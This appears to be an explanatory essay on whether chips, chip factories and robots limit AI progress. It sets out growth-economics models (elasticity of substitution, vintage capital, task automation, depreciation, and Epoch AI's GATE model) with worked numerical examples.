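# Chips, factories and robots as physical limits on AI progress

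## What does it mean for physical capital to limit AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on physical equipment. Companies train and run AI models in data centres on thousands of AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic these models use. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Economists count this equipment, and the factories that make it, as physical capital, meaning durable things that people produce in order to produce something else. To move goods or assemble parts, an AI system also needs robots or other machines. The plants that manufacture all this equipment can take years to build.

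Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much physical capital limits AI progress. Some expect chip and robot factories to determine the pace of progress. Others expect better software to get so much more out of existing chips that the factories matter little. Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how many chips exist and how fast that number grows, but much of it comes from people using "AI progress" and "bottleneck" to mean different things.

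### Three meanings of AI progress

"AI progress" may mean that models become more capable, so that a new model can do tasks no earlier one could. It may also mean that people get more AI work done by running more copies of a model or running them for longer, or that machines directed by AI produce more physical goods.

More capable models need compute, the computing work available for training, running or experimenting with AI models. The amount of compute depends on the number of chips and their speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a long essay on what very rapid AI progress would bring, estimates that the computation used in notable training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010. Large runs benefit from having many chips on one site. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre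 has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Running finished AI models (inference) and developing new ones compete for the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for serving users. In 2024, research and training had the larger share.

Efficiency and capability can still improve at different rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives each its own parameter. The first is the percentage by which a 1% rise in the level of technology increases the research work that AI supplies per unit of compute. The second is the percentage by which the same rise shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. If a company cuts the compute needed to run a model to a tenth, it gets ten times the work from its chips, but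 the model can't do any new tasks.

Physical output depends on robots, the chips that control them, factories, mines and power plants. It need not grow faster when AI algorithms improve faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a case in which AI gets better at an increasing rate at the narrow skill of improving AI algorithms, while the broader skills that raise economic output do not improve any faster than before.

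### Ideas and machines, stocks and flows

Finding an idea takes effort, but copying it takes almost none. If a programmer finds a faster training method, every laboratory that learns of it can use it on the chips it already has. Algorithmic efficiency measures this kind of progress, and it rises as the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

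A machine takes materials, factory time and labor to build and install, and it can work in only one place at a time. A better chip design adds no compute until a factory makes chips from it. Growth theorists call this kind of progress capital-embodied technical change.

So it matters whether a figure describes a stock or a flow. A stock is the amount that exists at a given moment, such as all the AI chips in service. A flow is an amount per period, such as the chips that factories deliver in a year. The two fit together simply:

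stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + deliveries − retirements

Factories are a stock too, and they produce the flow of new chips. A shortage of factories therefore limits how fast the stock of chips grows, but it doesn't reduce the number that already exist.

The usual unit for the chip stock is the H100 equivalent. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s, so the stock can grow through faster chips as well as more chips. The database counts chips on delivery, so it includes some that are not yet installed. It does not subtract retired chips, but these are few compared with recent additions.

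Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the world's cumulative stock has passed 15 million on this measure. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A stock that starts small can grow faster than the additions to it until the two rates converge.

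An argument that treats the stock of chips as fixed is reasonable over a period of months but gets worse quickly after that, because the stock keeps growing even if production doesn't. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025. As a rough illustration, suppose it rose from 5 million to 15 million H100 equivalents. If annual additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock reaches 40 million after one more year and about 100 million after two. If production instead stays flat at 10 million a year, the stock still grows by two thirds in the first year, to 25 million, and reaches 35 million in the second.

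### How far one input can replace another

Suppose a laboratory suddenly has ten times as many AI researchers as before, and the same chips. How much faster does its research go? That depends on how well thinking can stand in for computing, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution. A standard function with two inputs contains it:

Y = [aK^r + (1−a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital counts. The exponent r determines how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−r), is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies the function to AI research, with research compute as K and cognitive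 labour, whether human or AI, as L.

If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and extra labour can keep raising output without limit even with no more chips. If it is 1, the function is K^a L^(1−a), known as Cobb–Douglas, and each 1% increase in labour raises output by the same fraction of a per cent. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, so extra labour adds less and less, and output approaches a maximum of a^(1/r) × K, which only more capital can raise. If it is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

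The table shows the function at work with capital held constant, equal weights (a = 1/2), and output starting at 1.

| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

With an elasticity of 0.5, ten thousand times the labour at most doubles output. With an elasticity of 0.9, also below 1, the maximum is so high that the laboratory could increase output a great deal before reaching it. Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 determines what happens in the limit. Over the next few years, its exact value and the weight a each matter at least as much, though people often overlook this.

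Nobody has reliably measured the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in AI research. Whitfill and Wu estimate it from the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They get 2.58 if capital means raw compute, but a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero if it means the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimates differ because the price of compute fell sharply relative to researchers' wages, while the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages as the largest models grew. Companies also bought far more compute per researcher as it got cheaper, which suggests that raw compute can substitute for researchers. The data include only 27 observations and a good deal of guesswork, so Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which estimate is right.

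### The two positions

People who think factories set the pace of AI progress point first to the need for experiments. A researcher, human or artificial, may have many ideas for a better model, but testing the promising ones eventually takes a great many chips. Past improvements in algorithms came while companies were rapidly adding compute, and Cunningham and colleagues count this dependence on compute among the reasons to doubt a self-sustaining acceleration. The case is stronger outside the laboratory, because even a well-designed robot has to be physically built. A general result about complements supports this reasoning. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the slowest-improving tasks, the "weak links", hold back the rest. Automation makes growth accelerate in their model, but output is only 4% higher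 in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. The scarce input in the model is human labour rather than chips or robots, so the result supports the mechanism behind the factory view but does not estimate how scarce capital is.

Some people expect AI software to improve faster than chip production grows, because the same hardware already does much more work than it used to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a model cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in late 2022, and that less than three years later a better one cost about $0.04. It estimates that the number of AI "workers" at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, with a factor of 2.5 from growth in chips and a factor of 10 from efficiency. Efficiency may still have a lot of room to improve, since present models seem to need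 very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does. Abundant AI researchers could also make many discoveries with scarce chips by choosing their experiments more carefully and trying ideas at small scale first. If AI systems took over that research, their improvements might speed up the next round of research without new chips, a possibility known as a software-only intelligence explosion. The essay gives roughly even odds that such a loop would accelerate. It accepts that a lack of laboratories and equipment would hold back technology more broadly, but expects very fast progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, which need little of either.

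Both camps are interpreting the same history, in which chips and efficiency grew together, so it is hard to tell how fast efficiency would have grown if the chips had been held fixed.

### Ceiling, delay and price

"Bottleneck" is the word both camps use, and it can stand for a ceiling, a delay or a high price.

A ceiling is a level that output cannot pass, no matter how the other inputs change. In the first row of the table, output has a ceiling as long as capital stays fixed. Some parts of software also have ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a chip's arithmetic. If kernels run at 50% of the possible efficiency, they can improve by at most a factor of two.

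A delay means that the gains still come, but later. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) treats weak links as a delay of this kind, because large gains in growth have to wait until the vast majority of the links have been automated away. According to a summary from Princeton (2026), AI may bring explosive growth in the model that Jones built with Tonetti, but only after 75 years. Delays in building plants are much shorter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives lead times of one to three years for new power plants and high-tech factories, excluding time for permits, and cites Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took ten months.

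A high price is a milder limit, because a buyer can still get more by paying more. The five leading AI developers that Epoch AI tracks were using a total of about 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the sum of its central estimates, which are uncertain. That is around two fifths of the world stock of 15 million, so a developer short of chips can outbid others for them. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Buyers as a group cannot get more chips this way in any one quarter, because higher bids only change who gets the existing supply. Over a longer period, AI revenue can pay for more chips and the plants to make them, so a high price today may help end the shortage that caused it.

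Which of the three applies depends on the time span. If an acceleration in AI lasts six months, a chip factory that opens in two years is no help, and the existing stock is in effect a ceiling. Over a decade, the same two years are a delay. A claim that chips or robots are a bottleneck is very hard to test without a stated period.

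## How do growth models treat technology that is built into machines?

The first modern growth models treated technical progress as separate from machines. In the model that the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956, a new technique costs nothing to adopt and raises the output of all workers and equipment at once, however old the equipment is. A year later, Solow used this idea to measure technical progress as the growth in output that extra capital and extra hours of work don't account for.

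By 1960, Robert Solow had doubts about the older growth model. *Accounting for Growth* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 2001) quotes his complaint that it treats all progress as "something like time-and-motion study", a better way of organising equipment that a firm already owns. But many inventions are useful only once they are built into new equipment. A railway, for example, gets nothing from the diesel engine until it buys diesel locomotives.

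### Solow's vintages

In Solow's 1960 model each machine keeps the technology of the year in which it was new, called its vintage. The model measures the capital stock K by what the machines can do rather than by how many there are:

change in K = q × investment − d × K

Here d is the share of the stock that wears out each year, and q is the amount of effective equipment that one unit of spending buys. Technical progress appears only in q, which multiplies investment, so doubling q in a year when nobody invests does not raise output.

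Suppose a firm replaces 12.4% of its equipment every year, the rate of wear Greenwood and Jovanovic use for the United States. Machines twice as good then go on sale at the old price. After a year the firm's effective capital is up by about 12%, and after a little over five years it has made half of the eventual gain.

Actual delays have often been longer. Diesel locomotives arrived in the United States in 1925 but did not make up half of those in use until around 1951. Firms have already paid for their old machines, so it makes sense to keep running them for a while. An economy can also build only so much equipment in a year, so not everyone can switch at once. When American manufacturers took up electricity in the early 1900s, the early adopters tended to be in fast-growing industries such as tobacco and fabricated metals, which were buying new plant anyway.

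The growth accountant Edward Denison argued in 1964 that the distinction had little importance for policy, because making the average American machine a year younger would barely change output. His argument is reasonable for an economy that replaces its equipment at a steady pace, since progress then reaches production some years late but at the same rate. It is less convincing when technology suddenly speeds up, or when a new industry needs many times more equipment than exists. Greenwood and Jovanovic object that the right policy depends on where progress comes from. If equipment makers learn by producing, and their rivals learn from them too, then subsidising production can leave society better off, which the 1956 model gives no reason to expect.

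### Reading progress from the price of equipment

Solow's model also suggests a way to measure q. In a competitive market, the price of a machine relative to consumer goods shows how much consumption people give up to get it. If that price halves for a machine of the same quality, q has doubled.

In *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997) modeled growth in the postwar United States, separating progress built into new equipment from "neutral" progress, which raises the productivity of all inputs alike. They concluded that better equipment accounted for most of the growth.

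Greenwood and Jovanovic later did a similar calculation and put the share at 63%. The price of equipment relative to consumer goods had fallen by about 4% a year since the war, so they took q to be growing at 4%. They gave equipment a weight of 0.17 in production and buildings a weight of 0.13, as the 1997 paper had. With hours of work constant, long-run growth in their model is

growth of output = (neutral progress + 0.17 × growth of q) / (1 − 0.17 − 0.13)

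Equipment contributes 0.17 × 4% / 0.7, or almost one percentage point of growth a year. We divide by 0.7 because higher output funds more investment, which raises output again. Neutral progress, estimated at 0.38% a year, contributes about half a point.

This estimate is reliable only if price statistics properly account for quality and prices follow costs. It also makes an old puzzle worse. By Solow's 1957 method, American technical progress almost stopped after 1973, just as computers and robots were spreading. Counting the better equipment makes the capital stock grow faster, so even less of the growth in output is left over as neutral progress, and the slowdown looks deeper.

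Greenwood and Jovanovic think the time people need to adopt and master new machines helps explain the productivity slowdown. They simulate an economy in which q starts growing at 5% a year instead of 3.5% when information technology arrives. It takes about 25 years for half of the potential users to adopt the technology, and a plant needs roughly 15 years to get the most out of its equipment. Labour productivity stalls at first and passes its old trend only after about 30 years. Without the learning, it passes the trend ten years sooner. Because they chose many of these parameters themselves, the simulation shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't measure how much of the slowdown it accounts for.

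Learning can also raise output without new machines. The Lawrence No. 2 cotton mill in the United States added no equipment between 1836 and 1856, yet its output per hour grew by 2.3% a year. The mill is a counterexample to a strict reading of Solow's vintage model, and a precedent for people who expect better software to get much more out of existing chips. But people can only learn so much about one machine. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite a study of 2,000 firms in which learning raised a plant's productivity by 15% over its first fourteen years.

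### Machines that do only some of the tasks

The 63% calculation uses a Cobb–Douglas function, whose elasticity of 1 means that better machines never run into a ceiling.

In a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, producing anything takes many tasks, spread along a line from 0 to 1. Machines can do a share b of the tasks, and people do the rest. The tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1−r).

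Let the economy have K machines and L workers, and let Z be the productivity of a machine. Spread evenly, the machines deliver ZK/b units of work to each of their tasks. Each of the human tasks gets L/(1−b). Adding up the tasks gives

Y = [b(ZK/b)^r + (1−b)(L/(1−b))^r]^(1/r)

which simplifies to

Y = [b^(1−r)(ZK)^r + (1−b)^(1−r)L^r]^(1/r)

If r = −1, which makes the elasticity one half, and machines do half of the tasks, with K = L = 1, the formula becomes Y = 4/(1/Z + 1). Output is 2 when Z = 1, about 3.6 when machines are ten times as productive, and 3.96 when they are a hundred times as productive. As Z grows without limit, output approaches 4, only double its starting level, because the other half of the tasks still depends on the same number of people.

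Automating more tasks can raise output above this ceiling, but only if there are enough machines. If K and Z stay at 1 and machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, b rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and output falls from 2 to 1.6, because the same machines have to cover more tasks. No sensible firm would make that change until it had more or better machines.

### Jones and Liu's two kinds of innovation

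Benjamin Jones and Liu (2024) base *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* on these two kinds of change, better machines and more automated tasks. They set out to explain how economies can grow steadily when technical progress takes the form of better machines, which an old theorem seems to rule out. (Charles Jones, who worked on weak links with Tonetti, is a different economist.)

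Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that steady growth generally requires progress to act as though it multiplied workers and left machines unchanged. Suppose output and capital grow at the same constant rate, as they must in the long run if people invest a constant share of output, while the number of workers grows more slowly. If doubling both inputs doubles output, then output can keep pace with capital only if each worker counts for more and more. If progress multiplied machines too, effective capital would outgrow output, and with an elasticity of substitution below 1, capital's share of income would shrink towards zero. When the elasticity is exactly 1, it makes no difference which input progress multiplies, so the Cobb–Douglas calculation could combine steady growth with ever better equipment.

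The theorem is awkward because so much invention improves computers, aircraft and robots rather than workers. Jones and Liu resolve this by letting machines advance in two ways at once. Machines can get better at tasks they already do, which raises Z, or take over tasks from people, which raises b.

With an elasticity below 1, improving machines at the tasks they already do has the opposite effect on capital's share of income from automating new tasks. Improving the machines lowers capital's share, because their work becomes plentiful and cheap and more of the income goes to the people doing the scarce remaining tasks. Automating new tasks raises it by moving income from wages to the owners of machines. Jones and Liu (2022) called this a "tug of war" in the working-paper version.

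The task formula can show how the two sides come into balance. The table keeps r = −1 and L = 1, and in every row after the first, the economy has also built more machines.

| Case | b | Z | K | Output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Better machines only | 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 3.6 | 10% |
| More automated tasks only | 0.75 | 1 | 4 | 4.9 | 69% |
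| Both | 0.75 | 2.25 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Both again | 0.875 | 3.06 | 16 | 32 | 50% |

When both happen in the right proportion, output and capital each grow fourfold and capital keeps half of the income. This is the steady growth that Uzawa's theorem describes. Automation has halved the number of tasks left to people, so the same workers can put twice as much labour into each remaining task. In national statistics this looks like an improvement in workers, although all the inventions were machines.

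Z rises only a little from row to row, and if the pattern continued it would never pass 4. Every machine could still keep improving. When machines differ in quality, Z is an average weighted heavily towards the worst of them, because the tasks are complements, so it can stay low if newly automated tasks start out with poor machines.

Nothing in the table requires the two kinds of innovation to stay in proportion. Jones and Liu use this freedom to address the fall in labour's share of income and the slowdown in productivity growth. It is also a weakness, because a model that can produce a rising, falling or constant labour share can fit almost any history unless there is separate evidence on how fast machines are improving and how fast they are taking over tasks.

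### Why computing changed so little

Computers are the most extreme case of machines getting better at their own tasks. William Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014 (cited in *Hardware and Software*, Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024). Output growth did not change on a similar scale, and Jones and Liu say their framework can account for this limited effect of computing on the whole economy.

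This is less surprising given how complements work. Suppose that, at the starting point of the table, computers do a tenth of the tasks that belong to machines, or 5% of all tasks. If computing then becomes free and unlimited, firms can move the capital they used for it to their other machines, but output rises by only about a tenth, from 2 to about 2.21. Jones and Liu describe a similar effect in whole industries, with farming and manufacturing taking a smaller share of GDP as their machines improve.

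The same calculation would need a different value of b for AI. For most of their history, computers got faster at arithmetic and handling records but took over other work slowly. AI systems that can write, plan and do research would raise the share of tasks that machines do. In the task model, the gains from raising that share have no fixed ceiling, provided the economy builds enough machines to do those tasks.

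### Hardware and software as the two essential inputs

The models so far divide production into capital and labour. Growiec and colleagues think it should be divided into hardware and software instead. They argue from physics that to produce anything, something has to carry out a physical action, which takes energy, and something has to specify that action, which takes information. They call the first input hardware and the second software, so hardware includes human muscle as well as robots and chips, and software includes human thinking as well as computer programs.

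Within each group, people and machines can replace one another. A forklift replaces a porter, and a program replaces a clerk. But the two groups are complements, because a good plan doesn't lift anything by itself. The function is

Y = F(hardware, software)

with an elasticity of substitution below 1, and output is zero if either input is missing.

Chips are unusual in this framework because they are hardware but also limit how much work digital software can do. Since a program costs almost nothing to copy, Growiec and colleagues assume that it spreads to all the compute available. If AI eventually does all the thinking, software stops being scarce. The amount of hardware then determines the level of output, and the economy grows at the same rate as compute. Growiec and colleagues consider 20–30% a year a plausible rate, about ten times the current growth rate of world output.

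Chips, factories and other physical capital become the main limit on growth only once AI can do all the essential thinking. If some of that thinking always needs a person, human thinking remains the bottleneck and growth stays near its present rate of 2–3% a year.

Growiec and colleagues then fit the framework to US data for 1968–2019. They estimate that software grew by 3.5% a year and hardware by 1.8%, so hardware was already becoming the scarcer input. The data are limited because no statistical office divides work or equipment this way. The researchers had to assume, for instance, that people in more manual jobs use equipment with more hardware in it. In their main version, human thinking accounts for 42% of GDP growth, digital software for 28% and physical capital for 24%. When they use West German surveys to let the mix of tasks within each job change over time, digital software's share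 rises to 47% and physical capital's drops to 12%.

This doesn't contradict the 63% that Greenwood and Jovanovic attribute to better equipment, because the two calculations define technical progress differently. Greenwood and Jovanovic count a falling price of equipment as technical progress. Growiec and colleagues count a machine that moves a bigger load or performs more calculations as more hardware, and count only better instructions as technical progress.

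They also assume that hardware can't become more productive without limit, because thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of energy for each computation. This is hard to dispute for the very long run but is little help in predicting the coming decade. They report that the energy computers need for a given calculation has halved about every year and a half for sixty years. Without the assumption, better hardware and higher output could reinforce each other and growth could become explosive. Tom Davidson and his co-authors have worked out the exact condition for this.

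### Is the elasticity below 1?

Almost all the limits in these models come from an elasticity of substitution below 1. Growiec and colleagues give about 0.6 as the usual estimate for capital and labour as a whole. They arrive at 0.83 for hardware and software, and 0.36 for human thinking and digital software.

The last two figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Growiec and colleagues did not estimate them directly. They required hardware and software to be complements, then chose values that roughly reproduced the average growth of GDP, labour's share of income and the pay premium for mental work. The figure of 0.83 stayed the same when they changed the data on tasks, which gives some reassurance about its size but doesn't test whether the true value is below 1.

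The size of the elasticity matters a great deal. If we hold hardware at its 1968–2019 average and give it a weight of 0.44, as they do, then at an elasticity of 0.83, ten times as much software raises output 3.2-fold, and unlimited software raises it about 61-fold. At 0.6, the increases are 2.4-fold and 3.4-fold. Someone who accepts an elasticity of 0.6 therefore has much more reason to think that factories will soon hold AI back.

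Historical data can't easily show whether the elasticity is above or below 1. When capital builds up and labour's share of income falls, as it has in recent decades, the elasticity may be above 1, so that abundant capital takes a growing share of income. It may also be below 1, with machines taking over tasks fast enough to outweigh the fall in capital's share that accumulation would otherwise cause, as in the third row of the table. Total output and income shares look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an economist has to assume something about the direction of technical progress or find data on individual tasks.

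Estimates also depend on which two inputs they compare. The figure of 0.6 is for machines and workers in an economy where people did nearly all of the thinking, so it isn't direct evidence of how well AI can substitute for robots or for the chips in a laboratory. Even for research compute and researchers, Whitfill and Wu's two estimates fell on opposite sides of 1.

The most serious objection is that full automation would change the elasticity itself. Growiec and colleagues give the example of a job with two steps, where a computer can do the first but only a person can do the second. People and computers are complements in that job. Once a computer can also do the second step, they become substitutes, and an elasticity from the earlier period is no guide. Much then depends on which tasks are hard to automate and whether growth needs them, a distinction central to the economist Pascual Restrepo's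 work on bottlenecks.

The task model shows how large the difference can be. With machines ten times as productive and b fixed at one half, output was 3.6. If firms could use those machines for any task, they would assign them ten elevenths of the tasks, and output would be 11. Machines and people would in effect be perfect substitutes, and better machines could raise output without limit, even though the tasks would be as complementary as before. But a machine designed for one task often can't do another. Where a firm needs new equipment to automate the next task, it can replace people with machines only as fast as someone can build that equipment. An estimate from a few years of data will then make machines and people look harder to substitute for each other than they are over several decades.

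## What changes when AI hardware wears out fast and takes time to build?

A firm that automates a task has to keep buying machines, because the old ones break or become too outdated to be worth running. If d is the share of the stock that its owners lose each year and g is the rate at which they want it to grow, then

gross investment = (g + d) × stock

Gross investment is all spending on new equipment. Net investment is the part left after making good the losses, or g × stock.

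Suppose the world's AI chips are worth $1 trillion and lose 35% of their value a year, a round figure for illustration. Their owners must spend $350 billion a year to keep the stock's value constant. If they cut that spending by 10%, the stock shrinks by $35 billion, or 3.5%, within a year. American buildings and other structures lose only about 2.8% of their value a year, according to the official figures used in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026). Maintaining the value of $1 trillion of buildings therefore takes only $28 billion a year, and a 10% cut in that spending shrinks the stock by less than 0.3%.

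### Broken or merely outdated

A chip loses value when it fails, and also when better chips come out. Only failure reduces the amount of computing it can do.

Luduvice and Pinheiro, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compared the release prices of new AI accelerators, controlling for speed, memory and power draw. They found that the price for a given quality fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year. Information technology prices fell by roughly 12% a year during the 1990s boom. The accelerator estimates for the early years have wide margins of error, and those around the pandemic are noisy.

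Suppose that 10% of chips fail each year while prices fall by 27%. The stock loses about 34% of its value (0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66), close to the example above, and spending $350 billion keeps its value level. But at the lower prices, $350 billion buys almost half as much computing as the whole stock provided at the start, so total compute grows by nearly 40%. Even after the 10% cut in spending, it grows by a third. Anyone who argues that chips wear out fast should therefore specify whether they mean that chips fail or that they lose market value.

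For the owner, both losses are equally real. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft, apply the standard economic formula for the yearly cost of using equipment to AI. In words, it is

yearly cost = price × (required return + wear + rate at which prices fall)

With a required return of 5% and the rates above, a chip has to earn 42% of its purchase price in a year, while a building whose price holds steady has to earn less than 8%. Falling prices make a chip more expensive to own this year, even though they make compute cheaper next year. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put capital spending by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of about twice that for 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to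 match.

### Why net investment jumps around

Rice (2026), in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*, builds a growth model with two assets, AI capacity and conventional capital. AI capacity raises productivity and also produces digital services at low marginal cost. When Rice calibrates the model to advanced economies, AI capacity returns to its normal level with a half-life of about seven quarters, meaning that half of any gap closes in that time. Conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust.

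Short-lived equipment adjusts quickly because its owners are always replacing it. If owners held spending constant, a stock of equipment that lost a third of its value a year would close half of any gap to its long-run level in about seven quarters. Rice's half-life matches this figure, but it isn't an estimate of depreciation, since investors in a growth model also change how much they spend.

Rice finds that modest changes in gross spending can produce large swings in measured AI investment while the stock itself moves little. The effect is clearest in net investment, which for chips is the small difference between large spending and large losses. If the $1 trillion stock is growing by 5% a year, its owners spend $400 billion, with $350 billion replacing losses and $50 billion left as net investment. Raising spending by 10% increases net investment by 80%, to $90 billion, but leaves the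 stock only about 4% larger at the end of the year than it would have been. For buildings, the same rise in spending increases net investment by only 16%.

Factories receive gross orders, which cover replacements as well as growth. To expand a previously constant stock by 10% in one year, chip owners must increase their orders by 29%, whereas building owners must increase theirs more than fourfold. A short working life by itself therefore makes orders for chips steadier. Large swings in those orders need another explanation, such as changing expectations about AI.

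In the model, lowering quarterly depreciation by two percentage points is worth as much to people as 0.36% more consumption. A compute tax of the same size reduces the long-run AI stock by about a fifth.

### Paying to build faster: the GATE model

Chip plants take years to build, and economists can represent this as a delay or as an adjustment cost. With a delay, this year's deliveries depend on plants ordered years ago, however much buyers offer to pay now. With an adjustment cost, buyers can get more chips sooner if they pay more per chip.

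Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) uses an adjustment cost. It simulates a world economy in which an imaginary planner tries to make people as well off as possible over time by dividing output among consumption, AI hardware, research on chips and algorithms, and ordinary capital.

The planner's spending on hardware buys compute at a base price taken from Nvidia's H100, about 10^18 operations a year for each dollar. Fast expansion costs extra. If x is the year's gross additions as a share of the existing stock, the formula in the technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), implies that each unit costs

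[(1 + ax)^c − 1] / (acx)

times the base price. By default, a is 2 years and c is 4. Adding as much compute in a year as already exists then costs ten times the base price. At high rates of expansion, doubling the additions takes about sixteen times the money.

Wear then removes 30% of the stock a year. The heat that computers give off also limits how much of the stock is usable. If Q is the stock and M is the maximum usable compute, usable compute is Q/(1 + Q/M), which is almost all of a stock much smaller than M but half of a stock equal to M. By default, M is about twenty billion times the compute available for running AI at the start of 2025, so heat has no noticeable effect for a long time. Better algorithms multiply all usable compute to give "effective compute", while better hardware, as in Solow's vintages, improves only new chips.

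The planner divides effective compute between training and running AI. Training determines which tasks AI can do. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and once training passes about 10^30.5 operations, each further tenfold increase adds roughly 15 percentage points. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. Running a model for longer can replace part of the training, up to a limit.

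The compute left for running AI determines how many "digital workers" there are. A digital worker doing the hardest tasks needs about 10^24 operations a year, which takes around thirty H100s. Digital and human workers produce output together with ordinary capital. The tasks are complements, as in the task model, so the ones AI can't yet do limit how much the rest can add to output. The planner reinvests part of the output in more compute, and the cycle repeats.

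Few of the settings are direct measurements.

| Setting | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Base price of compute | $1 for 10^18 operations a year | Price and speed of the H100 |
| Wear of chips | 30% a year | GPU failures in one supercomputer |
| Timescale of adjustment, a | 2 years | Past construction times of chip plants |
| Steepness of adjustment, c | 4 | Judgement that chip supply is harder to expand than other capital |
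| Maximum compute | 2 × 10^38 operations a year | Calculation from chip physics, with 1% of the Earth's energy budget as an assumption |
| Training needed to automate all tasks | 10^36.5 operations | Comparisons with human brains and evolution |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.61 | Midpoint of a range of estimates for whole economies |

The supercomputer was Titan, which ran 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019. They lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, which would imply a rate of about 36% a year rather than GATE's 30%. But replacements installed in 2017 lasted much longer, so the early units may have been less reliable than usual. Luduvice and Pinheiro use a rate of 15.6% for AI capital, taken from another paper, which is about half of GATE's. Neither rate measures failures among today's AI chips.

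### Growth with and without adjustment costs

The next table applies GATE's default formulas to the $1 trillion stock, assuming that its owners spend $1 trillion a year and that neither hardware nor software improves. The figures are in trillions of dollars at the base price.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment costs | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.05 | 2.81 | 3.33 |
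| Default adjustment costs | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.44 |

Adjustment costs slow the growth of the stock and also lower its final level, because the formula applies them to replacements as well as expansion. Replacing 30% of the stock each year, with no growth, costs 2.3 times the base price. The extra cost is odd for an industry whose existing plants already make that many chips.

The default costs also look too steep for recent years. Epoch AI estimates that the real chip stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In GATE, growth that fast would cost about 21 times the base price, but companies paid roughly the base price for H100s during this expansion. GATE's costs are consistent with that only if nearly all of the H100 price was a premium for scarcity. But a real delay can be stricter than any cost in GATE, because the model's planner can always get more compute immediately by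 paying enough.

Even with adjustment costs this steep, the simulated economy grows extremely fast. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, who worked on the model, report that world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI has automated about 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year once it has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. They then add three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that automation will get past 30% of tasks, and workers can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

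Both simulations include adjustment costs, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect on economic growth. Without these costs, the planner would have more compute sooner and growth would accelerate earlier. How much earlier depends on how much the planner would then choose to invest, but the table holds investment fixed.

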